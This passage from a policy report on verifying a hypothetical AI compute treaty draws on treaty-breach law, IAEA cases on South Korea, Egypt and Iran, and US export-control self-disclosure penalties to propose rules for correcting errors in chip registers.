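Even with these powers, auditors seem to uncover only a small share of detected frauds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has studied fraud against employers since 1996. According to The American Genius, an earlier ACFE study of more than 1,400 cases found that external audits had uncovered 3 per cent of them and that 7 per cent had been discovered by accident.

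The 3 per cent figure is old and covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it does not measure the chance that an audit will catch a fraud. It also leaves out frauds that people avoided because they expected an audit. Many of the cases were also too small for auditors to be looking for them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). For a company with $10 million in pre-tax profit, a materiality threshold of 5 per cent is $500,000, nearly five times that loss. Still, the public expects more of auditors, and the IAASB revised its fraud standard partly in response to concern about their role in detecting fraud. IAASB (2025) described the revision as a way to enhance public trust.

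Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in the 2026 study, and more than half of those tips came from employees. A compute treaty could give data-centre staff a safe way to report, though staff in some countries would risk much more than a corporate whistleblower does. Informants can also be mistaken or have motives of their own, so inspectors could use a tip to decide where to look, but not as proof.

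The typical fraud in the study lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. In that time, the 70 chips could complete about two-thirds of a 10^24 FLOP run, and all 130 unresolved chips could complete all of it.

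## Technical breach, material breach and who makes the finding

An auditor would call the 70 missing chips material because they exceed the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If that treaty were in force, other governments would ask whether the loss had breached it, and whether the breach was serious enough for them to stop observing the treaty. International law is fairly clear about what counts as a breach, but it is vaguer about how serious a breach must be and often leaves open who decides.

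### Breach without intention

The usual starting point is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

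This definition does not mention intention, so an honest mistake can be a breach unless the obligation itself requires intent or knowledge. If a compute treaty told each state to keep an accurate register, a clerk who scanned a pallet twice would put the state in breach. If the treaty only prohibited knowingly false registers, the same mistake would not be a breach. Auditors ask early whether a misstatement is an error or a fraud, but between states the difference usually matters more later, when the other states decide how to respond.

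An inaccurate declaration is the state's own act, even if the wrong figure came from a private company and no official knew about the error. A government could object that a company's conduct is not normally attributable to the state, but the government itself submits the declaration. Reasonable care would be a defence only if the treaty required care rather than accuracy.

Under a strict duty of accuracy, breaches would be routine. If one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the fictional data centre's register of 100,000 chips would contain ten errors at every update. No treaty could survive if each error entitled the other side to leave.

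### What a material breach allows

The *Vienna Convention* on the Law of Treaties (1969) reserves the strongest responses for a material breach. Article 60 defines this as repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other can invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. If the treaty has more parties, the options depend on who responds.

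| Who responds to the breach | What Article 60 allows |
|---|---|
| All the other parties, if they agree unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the violator |
| Any other party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty for itself |

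The last row could matter a great deal for compute. If one state secretly trained a model far above the agreed ceiling, the others would be keeping to the ceiling for nothing, so each could claim that its position had radically changed.

Article 60 requires the violated provision to be essential but does not specify how serious the violation must be. Lawyers disagree about whether the violation must also be significant. Inspectors could hardly verify a compute treaty without a chip register, so the duty to keep one is arguably essential. Read literally, Article 60 would then make a single mistyped serial number a material breach. Requiring the violation to be significant would exclude the typing error, but the parties would still have to argue about the 70 chips.

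A state that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the other parties in writing, giving its reasons and the measure it proposes. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after 12 months, either can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. In about three months, 430 of the fictional site's chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A compute treaty could set faster rules, because Article 60 leaves a treaty's own provisions on breach intact.

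Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if it learns the facts and then accepts, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty continues in operation. A government that ignored missing chips for years to keep relations smooth might no longer be able to cite them as a breach. It therefore has a reason to record an objection even when it does not plan to act on it.

### Breaches that governments call technical

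Governments informally use "technical breach" to mean a violation of procedure that does not threaten a treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention has no such category. A government that uses the term accepts that someone broke a rule but suggests that nobody should respond strongly, so an accused state and its allies have a reason to prefer it.

American practice shows how much these labels depend on policy. Under the 1976 understanding on nuclear test yields, the United States was willing not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. In its 2014 compliance report, the State Department said that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States did not use the strongest label, material breach, until December 2018, about six weeks after President Trump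 had announced that it would leave the treaty. Russia had made the violation worse by deploying the missile in the meantime, but the declaration also suited a government that had already decided to leave.

### Resolution 1441 on Iraq

Negotiators can reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance what will count as a material breach. The UN Security Council did this for Iraq in November 2002. It took the term "material breach" from treaty law, although Iraq's duty to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came from earlier Council resolutions rather than a disarmament treaty.

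The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq already in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes and of any chemical, biological or nuclear work it said was unrelated to weapons. Under paragraph 4, a further material breach would consist of false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully. Read strictly, this required both, so a false declaration was not enough by itself. But the United Nations press release containing the text, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), summarised the rule as covering any false statement or omission.

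The resolution did not settle how serious a failure had to be to count as a material breach. *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, a section of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, reports that Foreign Secretary Jack Straw told Parliament a material breach meant "something significant". A pattern of minor actions could qualify if it showed that Iraq did not intend to comply. American government lawyers said any noncompliance was enough, because the resolution required Iraq to cooperate "fully". They understood the British worry about trivial breaches, such as an hour's delay in letting inspectors into a site, but thought Iraq's noncompliance was much more serious than that.

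#### Who could declare the breach

The finding could be used to justify war. In 1990 the Council had authorised force against Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait, and in 1991 it had set the conditions of a ceasefire. The American and British governments argued that a sufficiently serious breach of those conditions would revive the 1990 authorisation. Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, accepted the argument in principle but warned that it was controversial and that few academic lawyers agreed with it.

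Paragraph 4 said that a further breach "will be reported to the Council for assessment", without saying who would report it or whether the Council had to reach a decision. Other paragraphs required the chief inspectors to report any Iraqi failure and the Council to meet at once to "consider the situation". France had proposed that a failure count as a material breach only "when assessed by the Security Council". The United States and Britain resisted this wording, and Straw later wrote that they had deliberately not specified who would determine a breach.

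Governments could therefore vote for the same text and interpret it differently. Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors had the authority to report violations. The American lawyers called the inspectors "reporters not assessors" and argued that whether Iraq was in breach was an objective fact that any state could judge for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared this view. Britain had traditionally held that the Council had to assess breaches of the ceasefire.

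British practice moved away from that position within ten days. On 6 March 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair told the Cabinet that the Security Council should determine whether Iraq was cooperating fully. The next day, Goldsmith advised that there was a "reasonable case" for using force without another resolution, but that a court might well disagree. He said the case would need strong evidence of noncompliance and that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. By 13 March he had concluded that the "better view" was that force would be lawful. His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, calling this "a judgment for the Prime Minister". Blair's office replied on 15 March that it was his unequivocal view that Iraq had done so.

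Many governments thought the finding of material breach was the Council's to make, but Blair's office made it in a short letter. The Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what specific grounds Blair had relied on. He had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence, and the exchange of letters did not mention the inspectors' views.

A draft resolution from the United States, Britain and Spain would have settled the question by making breach the default if the Council deadlocked. Iraq would have failed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. That conclusion would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, the support normally required for a finding against Iraq, so an American or British veto could have kept Iraq in breach. The sponsors could not find a majority, and the invasion began without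 a vote on the draft.

#### What the searches found

The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its old undeclared stocks of chemical weapons, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. But it concluded that Saddam Hussein still intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions were lifted and conditions were right.

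The searchers also found that Iraq's intelligence service had run secret, undeclared laboratories from 1991 to 2003. The Independent reported that the laboratories tested chemicals and poisons mainly for intelligence operations, and that there was no evidence they produced chemical or biological weapons agents. Since the resolution required Iraq to declare even chemical work unrelated to weapons, leaving the laboratories out could well have been an omission under paragraph 4. Iraq may therefore have broken the rule on declarations without having the weapons that governments were worried about.

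A compute treaty could repeat this problem if it made every false declaration a material breach. Inspectors might find that a state had left a 50-chip university cluster out of its register, and a rival could cite the omission to claim the right to leave the treaty, even if the cluster had only run weather models. If the treaty had only two parties, no council could contradict the claim.

### How the IAEA reaches a finding

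Nuclear safeguards divide the task of deciding whether a state is in breach among three groups. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) describes the procedure in the agency's founding Statute and its model agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons. Carlson formerly ran Australia's safeguards office and also co-wrote the 2024 paper on safeguards culture.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any noncompliance to the Director General. The Director General must pass the report to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member governments. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. By 2022 the Board had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

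The model agreement adds two paragraphs for less clear cases. Under paragraph 18, the Board can require a state to take a step that is essential and urgent for verification. A refusal strengthens the case against the state. Paragraph 19 lets the Board make its report even without proof of diversion, when the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

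Under paragraph 19 the Board "may" report, while under the Statute it "shall". Carlson, relying on an American history of the negotiations, explains that "may" was not meant to let the Board find noncompliance and then not report it. The negotiators doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion conclusively, so they gave the Board the power to act on strong suspicion. They also wanted to protect states from accusations over trivial matters.

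The wording could still put an honest state in a difficult position, because inspectors can almost never rule diversion out completely. Carlson argues that the Board should use the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board cannot conclude that the state diverted material just because it does not know what happened to that material. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the IAEA has to investigate it seriously.

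If a state refuses to cooperate by blocking inspectors and making no honest effort to find an alternative, Carlson thinks the Board can find noncompliance without deciding whether any material is missing.

Carlson also argues that noncompliance means a material breach, since a lesser breach would hardly warrant a report to the Security Council. This is an interpretation, as the Statute refers to "any" noncompliance and the IAEA's glossary defines noncompliance as a violation of the agreement, without requiring it to be serious. The table applies the tests to a hypothetical compute treaty that requires an accurate register and access for inspectors.

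| Incident | A breach? | Material breach under Article 60? | Noncompliance, on Carlson's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped serial number, with the right chip in the rack | Yes | Only on a literal reading | No |
| Seventy chips missing, with the state helping to look for them | Yes | Arguable | Not unless forbidden use is the likelier explanation or the verifier cannot rule it out after a full inquiry |
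| Agreed access refused, with no substitute offered | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Secret training run above the ceiling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The IAEA Board's handling of South Korea shows how much discretion the Board has. In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared work going back to about 1980. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, gives the quantities and South Korea's explanations.

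| Undeclared work | Quantity | South Korea's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide used, yielding a very small amount of barely enriched uranium | A test of a way to make power-reactor fuel |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium; less than 40 mg expected in the final solution | The scientists' own curiosity |
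| Uranium metal production, 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium | Scientists acted without the government's knowledge |
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 200 mg, enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most | Part of a wider project on non-nuclear materials, approved only by the institute's head |

The amounts were tiny by weapons standards. The 0.7 grams of plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. The same fraction of a 10^24 FLOP training ceiling would be about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in roughly five hours at 30 per cent utilisation.

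South Korea's conduct was harder to excuse than the quantities of material involved. In 1983 it reported the irradiated uranium to the IAEA as discarded, unirradiated fuel. In 1997 environmental samples from the site revealed particles containing plutonium, but when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any separation work. It admitted the experiment only in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the result. It also refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in 2002 and again in 2003, and kept insisting that the laser programme used no nuclear material. South Korea violated the agreement by failing to report the work, but not necessarily by refusing the visits, which the IAEA had requested as a voluntary measure.

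The claim that scientists had acted alone was plausible for small experiments, but the state still had a duty to report them. Another reason for caution, noted by the Arms Control Association, was that South Korea had run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and ended it under American pressure.

ElBaradei called the failures "a matter of serious concern" but reported that South Korea was now cooperating actively, had supplied the missing accounting reports and showed no sign of continuing the experiments. Some questions remained open. South Korea had no operating records for the plutonium experiment, and it had dismantled the laboratories that made uranium metal, so inspectors could not confirm how much metal they had produced. Material said to have come from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which is not mined but left over from enrichment.

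The Board closed its discussion fifteen days after the report. In its statement (IAEA, 2004), the Board repeated the phrase "serious concern" and noted that "the quantities of nuclear material involved have not been significant". It welcomed South Korea's corrections and encouraged it to keep cooperating. The Board did not report South Korea to the Security Council, and its statement did not explain why the failures fell short of noncompliance.

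### Egypt's unreported material

In February 2005 ElBaradei reported that Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material, facilities and experiments. According to Dawn, the report described the amounts of material as small but called Egypt's repeated failures to report on time "a matter of concern". Some of the activities predated Egypt's 1982 safeguards agreement, but Egypt should have reported them once the agreement took effect.

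Egypt said it had not clearly understood its obligations, especially for small quantities of material used in research. That mistake is believable, but less so each time a state repeats it. According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt cooperated with the investigation, and the IAEA's findings up to then were consistent with its account. Egypt had either stopped the activities or placed them under IAEA monitoring, and nothing indicated a weapons programme. The Board considered the case between 2005 and 2008 and made no finding of noncompliance, as in South Korea's case.

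The Board may not have had all the relevant facts about Egypt. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American research institute, complained that ElBaradei's 2005 report had left out an important admission. Egypt's nuclear authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material in the country. In 2007 inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt, and the IAEA did not tell the Board promptly. The particles could have counted against Egypt. The admission could have helped Egypt, since a weak regulator makes honest failures more likely, but it also meant that Egypt could not vouch for its own declaration.

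### Discretion and unequal treatment

Carlson defends the Board's freedom to treat similar failures differently. An undeclared activity creates a presumption that the state may be diverting material, and the state has to dispel it. The Board should then consider the type and amount of material, any sign of weapons research, and whether the activity fits a realistic route to a bomb. It should also consider innocent causes, such as misunderstanding, poor training or a regulator without enough independence. Carlson says South Korea and Egypt had all of these problems. A secret enrichment plant would be serious enough for the Board to conclude that diversion was the most likely explanation.

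Critics see favouritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared South Korea with Iran, because the IAEA reported on both in the same week of November 2004. It argued that South Korea had admitted every kind of violation found in Iran up to 2003. Unlike Iran at the time, South Korea had also enriched uranium to a level that, in the article's view, could only show an interest in weapons. Yet the Board dropped South Korea's case and continued to investigate Iran.

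The comparison is fair about the type of violation but weak on scale. South Korea's laboratory test made 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with enrichment peaking at 77 per cent, which does not prove that anyone wanted a bomb. Iran was building a large enrichment plant. The IAEA was also still checking South Korea's account after the Board had finished its discussion. On Carlson's criteria, the Board could reasonably treat the two countries differently.

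The charge of unequal treatment is stronger against the Board's reasoning. South Korea had concealed its plutonium experiment for more than twenty years, filed a false report about it and cooperated fully only when the evidence was hard to deny. The Board might have treated a less popular government more harshly for the same conduct, and readers can't tell from its short statement. Carlson himself finds it surprising that the IAEA has no accepted definition of noncompliance. He accepts that flexibility can seem useful, but warns that a lack of clarity and consistency could damage the credibility of safeguards. He wants the IAEA and its members to agree on what the terms mean.

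Part of the difficulty comes from the Statute, which requires the Board to inform the Security Council once it finds noncompliance. The Board therefore cannot formally record a modest violation without treating it as a matter of international security. If it thinks this response excessive, it has good reason to avoid the finding. The Board criticised South Korea by expressing "serious concern", without deciding the legal question. In the Iraq case, a finding of material breach could lead to war, so governments had an even stronger reason to fight over who could make it.

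A compute treaty would do better to separate the finding of a breach from the penalty. The competent body could record that a state had broken its duty to keep an accurate register and then decide, with published reasons, whether the breach was material and what should follow. Minor findings would become routine, and states could compare how the body had treated each case. The body would still need discretion, since a small amount of undeclared compute can conceal serious work. An undeclared run of 10^20 FLOP would be harmless if it were a student's exercise but alarming if it were a test of software that disguises training as inference.

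This would work less well in a treaty between only the United States and China, because neither would accept the other as judge. They could appoint a neutral panel to establish the facts, or agree beforehand which breaches were minor and how a state should correct them. Either way, they would have to decide how much credit a state gets for disclosing a breach itself. South Korea disclosed its laser experiments in its first declaration under new reporting rules, but admitted separating plutonium only after inspectors had found the traces. The Board's statement praised its cooperation without distinguishing the disclosure from the admission.

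## Credit for reporting one's own error

The IAEA's Board never said how much South Korea had gained by reporting its laser experiments itself. Two American enforcement agencies, by contrast, publish in advance how much they reduce penalties for voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting one's own violation before the authority learns of it. They are the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, including those on AI chips.

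### One sale, four penalties

OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the violator disclosed the violation and whether the case is egregious. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, OFAC judges egregiousness mainly by whether the violator acted wilfully or recklessly and knew about the conduct. OFAC also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the violator's characteristics.

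Suppose a dealer sells one used accelerator to a sanctioned buyer for $20,000. Under the main sanctions law, the maximum penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, so the maximum here is $377,700.

| | Dealer disclosed the sale | Dealer did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $10,000 (half the value of the sale) | $25,000 (a scheduled amount) |
| Egregious | $188,850 (half the maximum) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

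The $25,000 comes from the schedule in *Appendix A to Part 501*, OFAC's penalty guidelines, which set that amount for any sale from $10,000 up to $25,000. The two larger figures come from OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). A government shutdown stopped statisticians from producing the price data needed to raise them for 2026, so Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the old amounts. OFAC can adjust the base penalty up or down for the circumstances of a case.

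In this example, disclosure cuts the base penalty by 50 or 60 per cent, but the base penalty for an egregious case is 15 to 19 times that for an ordinary one. A dealer that confesses to a deliberate sale therefore faces a base penalty more than seven times that of a dealer that hides an honest mistake. OFAC still has to investigate intent after a confession, and so would a compute verifier.

OFAC sets separate, lower maximum penalties for paperwork violations: $3,642 for filing a required report up to 30 days late, $7,289 for filing it later than that, and $73,011 for failing to keep required records. The tenfold difference between very late reports and missing records would make sense for compute too, because an inspector can still use a record that arrives late.

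### Minor mistakes and serious violations

BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* describes a fast track for minor or technical violations. A company that reports one receives a warning letter or a no-action letter within 60 days of its final submission. It can list several in one spreadsheet each quarter, with a short account of what caused them, why they were not significant and what it has done about them. Examples include immaterial errors in export filings, records lost to a flood or a computer virus, and using the wrong licence exception when another was available.

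BIS (2024) said when it wrote these policies into regulation that it wanted to concentrate limited resources on serious cases. A compute verifier would have the same need, because fully investigating every wrong entry in a large register would leave inspectors little time for anything else.

For a serious violation, BIS recommends that the company review up to five years of its exports, and assigns an agent and a lawyer to the case. Goodwin's *Bigger Fish to Fry* (2024) lists the factors that keep a case off the fast track, including concealment, deliberate violations and wilful ignorance of warning signs. An obvious weakness is that the company first decides which track its case belongs on. BIS demands the full account if it suspects the company left out an aggravating factor.

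Since 2023, BIS has also treated deliberate nondisclosure of a significant violation as an aggravating factor. According to BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, this applies when a company uncovers a significant apparent violation of its own and chooses not to report it. This could give managers a reason not to look for violations, although ignoring warning signs can itself count against them.

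The fast track was still in place in August 2026. The larger recent change was in criminal enforcement, where the Justice Department adopted a single policy for the whole department in March 2026. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* explains that a company that discloses a violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can now generally expect not to be prosecuted. Previously, in national security cases, it could expect a non-prosecution agreement, which is less favourable.

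*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties are rising while the government provides less training and outreach. Less training will probably lead to more honest mistakes, and higher penalties make those mistakes more expensive.

### Settlements in the chip industry

The German company Bosch was the first to avoid prosecution under the new policy in a national security case. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold about $72.4 million worth of sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without the American licences they needed. Bosch disclosed the sales and cooperated. In June 2026, BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the exports and about a quarter of the usual maximum.

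BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces Bosch's violations to an email of 25 August 2020, in which a compliance employee confused a rule about American parts inside a product with a rule about American technology used to make it. Eight days later a supplier sent a letter explaining the second rule. An American colleague then asked detailed questions about the production lines, and an executive at the sensor subsidiary replied that the team could not spare the time. In 2023 another employee forwarded guidance that contradicted the 2020 email. The executive asked to meet the employee in person, but BIS found no evidence of any follow-up.

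The first mistake seems to have been honest, but that does not explain why managers relied on the email for four years. In a compute case, a verifier should ask both when the operator first had a specific reason to doubt its figures and when it admitted they were wrong.

The American company Applied Materials also misread a rule, but it paid four times as much as Bosch relative to the value of its sales. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Applied Materials moved the final assembly of some chipmaking machines to South Korea and wrongly concluded that those machines no longer needed a licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) sets a penalty of $252.5 million, twice the equipment's value of $126.25 million. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement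 with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes that as the legal maximum.

Disclosure should not be credited with the whole difference between these two penalties. Applied Materials sold more sensitive equipment, and it had set up a new production process for a single restricted customer after a direct warning. In its order, BIS does not give a lack of disclosure as the reason for the amount.

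Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, lost a penalty discount by not reporting its own violations. In 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million in all over exports to China. Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* reports that Cadence received no credit for self-disclosure and only part of the credit for cooperation, because it had not taken the initiative in producing messages from its staff in China or arranging interviews with them. Nobody can know what Cadence would have paid if it had come forward.

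Exyte, which builds chip factories, disclosed its violations and paid a penalty of $1.5 million, when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says BIS officials have stressed that disclosures rarely lead to penalties, and it counts Exyte among a small group of exceptions.

The firm does not say what share of disclosures end without a penalty, and even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. If most disclosures concern filing errors, most would have ended without a penalty anyway. A useful figure would compare disclosed and undisclosed violations of similar seriousness, but the authorities never learn about many of the undisclosed ones.

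### When disclosure pays

A discount of one half is a weak incentive to confess if the violator doubts that anyone will catch it. In the egregious version of the $20,000 sale, a dealer that confesses is certain to pay $188,850, while one that stays silent pays $377,700 only if OFAC finds out. A dealer that cared only about the expected penalty would confess if the chance of discovery were above 50 per cent. In the ordinary version, the threshold is 40 per cent.

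At the fictional data centre, a single hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has a 2.5 per cent chance of setting off a two-sigma alarm. Halving the penalty for operators who confess would persuade very few to report that run, because confessing lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. Doubling the penalty for deliberate silence would lower that threshold to 25 per cent, still ten times the chance of an alarm.

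Credit therefore works best for errors that inspectors would probably find anyway, such as missing chips. The calculation leaves out reputational damage and informants, both of which make silence riskier. It also assumes that violators know their chance of discovery, which they can usually only guess.

US experience suggests that easier procedures alone may not change much. BIS introduced the fast track in June 2022. When it updated the policy the following year, it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. That was early evidence, and what companies reported could have changed even if the total did not.

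### Libya's second declaration

States sometimes correct a false declaration and receive mild treatment. Under Muammar Gaddafi, Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, but it left some weapons out of the declaration. Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, and in November of that year the new government told the OPCW it had found more mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that these were chemical weapons.

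The OPCW did not suspend Libya's rights. Its members let Libya continue destroying its weapons after the Convention's final deadline of April 2012, and Canada, Germany and the United States helped with money or equipment. Libya destroyed the last of its filled munitions in January 2014.

It was easy to be lenient with Libya because inspectors could count the shells and the government that had hidden them was gone. The new rulers could blame Gaddafi for the lie and gain standing abroad by telling the truth. Libya is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would admit to its own lie. South Korea's report on its laser experiments is a closer comparison, although the government could still blame its scientists.

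Under a compute treaty, a new government or data centre manager might inherit a false register and have strong reason to correct it. The people who falsified it would have much less to gain from correcting it.

### Late and partial admissions

A state might report an error only because it expects discovery. If inspectors announce a visit on Monday and the operator reports 70 missing chips on Tuesday, the report saves them some work but is poor evidence of honesty. OFAC does not count a disclosure as voluntary if it or another agency has already discovered the violation or a substantially similar one. A treaty could similarly deny credit for reports made after the verifier announces an inspection or asks about the chips. Unannounced inspections would help, because an operator that cannot predict the date has to report early to be sure of receiving credit.

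This still rewards an operator that hears a rumour and confesses just in time. The verifier probably has to accept that, because a rule designed to exclude every self-interested confession would also discourage useful ones.

A small admission could also distract from a large violation. An operator might report the 70 missing chips so that inspectors search one storeroom while 1,000 undeclared chips run elsewhere. OFAC gives no credit under its guidelines for a disclosure that contains false information. The treaty's credit should likewise cover only the chips and jobs that the correction lists, and the verifier should keep its right to inspect everything else. If inspectors found that the operator had knowingly left out related chips, the operator would lose the credit for the 70 as well.

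A violation could also be buried among hundreds of trivial entries in a report like BIS's quarterly spreadsheets. A verifier would need to look for common causes and add up the corrections across a country, as auditors do with small misstatements.

### Why a state might stay silent

A company that reports its own violation deals with authorities that can promise leniency and keep that promise. Holland & Knight (2026) describe Bosch's penalty and the decision not to prosecute as a coordinated resolution. No verifier could make such a promise on behalf of every government in a treaty. If a state admitted leaving 1,000 chips out of its register, a rival might call the omission a material breach and cite the state's own report as proof.

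The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so negotiators could agree that a timely correction is not by itself a ground for suspending or leaving the treaty. The verifier could also keep the details confidential and publish only the number of corrections and the number of chips involved. Neither measure would stop a rival from using the admission politically. In a treaty between only the United States and China, the rival might be the verifier, so confidentiality would do little to keep the details from it.

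Making corrections routine would offer some protection. Both countries would have errors in their large registers and would file corrections every quarter, so a government that denounced the other's errors could expect the same in return. The first few cases would matter a great deal. Troutman Pepper Locke warn that if the American government penalises disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with problems internally. States would have even more reason to do so.

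### What a correction window would have to specify

A correction window is a period in which a state can correct its declaration and receive credit for doing so. It would come before any formal question from the verifier. The terms below are a proposal, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Minor errors | Fast track if the operator has located every chip and no unapproved training took place |
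| Serious errors | Full inquiry, with credit for the early report |
| Start | When staff first receive specific evidence of the error |
| Length | 14 days, or 72 hours if the error involves more than 500 chips |
| Early close | When the verifier announces an inspection, arrives for one, or asks about the same chips or work |
| Contents | Old and new entries, serial numbers, dates, cause, and when staff noticed the error |
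| Search | The operator checks its other sites for the same error over the past year |
| Custody | The chips stay switched off and under seal until the verifier checks them |
| Credit | The correction alone cannot support a finding of material breach |
| Loss of credit | The report is knowingly false or incomplete, or the operator keeps repeating the error |
| Silence | Knowingly leaving an error uncorrected is a separate breach |

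The start of the reporting period matters most. If it began only when senior managers accepted that the register was wrong, they could delay it by not reading their email, as Bosch's case suggests. The length of the period depends on how much computation the chips could do in that time. At 30 per cent utilisation, 500 chips could complete almost a fifth of a 10^24 FLOP run in 14 days, and 2,800 could complete all of it.

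The custody rule follows American practice. After a known export violation, nobody may use, repair or move the item without BIS's permission, but BIS normally approves its return to the United States. An operator that found undeclared chips would need a quick, predictable way to bring them back into lawful use. Otherwise it might decide that reporting them was not worth the lost computing time.

The first declaration would need a longer window for corrections, perhaps six months, because governments do not always know what they own. A state could exploit this by declaring too little and then adding only the chips that the verifier seemed to know about. The verifier should therefore keep its estimates private until the window closes.

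At the fictional site, the operator could have used the window to report that 350 spare chips were in a warehouse across town. The verifier would have checked the serial numbers and closed the matter. An early report of the 70 missing chips would still have led to a full inquiry, because they exceed the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, but it would have spared the operator a separate charge of concealment. The state would have received no credit for reclassifying 15 per cent of its chip-time, because it did so only after the verifier had asked.

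## Closing a file without an answer: Iran's nuclear programme

When a state neither corrects nor explains a false declaration, the verifier has to decide how long to keep asking. The IAEA has been asking Iran about undeclared nuclear work since 2002. In December 2015 the IAEA's Board of Governors closed the questions about possible weapons work, although Iran had not answered all of them, because closing them helped a wider nuclear deal go ahead. Within four years, new evidence had raised many of the same questions again.

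### Hidden experiments and the finding of 2005

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, one of them an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors who followed up in 2003 found that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had secretly used nuclear material to test centrifuges, enrich uranium with lasers, make uranium metal and separate a little plutonium. In November 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Board that Iran had breached its reporting obligations, but that inspectors had so far found no evidence of a link to weapons.

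The Board waited almost two years before it found Iran in noncompliance. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, and the Board made its finding on 24 September, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. The finding was based mainly on failures inspectors had reported in 2003, so its timing owed more to the negotiations than to new evidence about the past.

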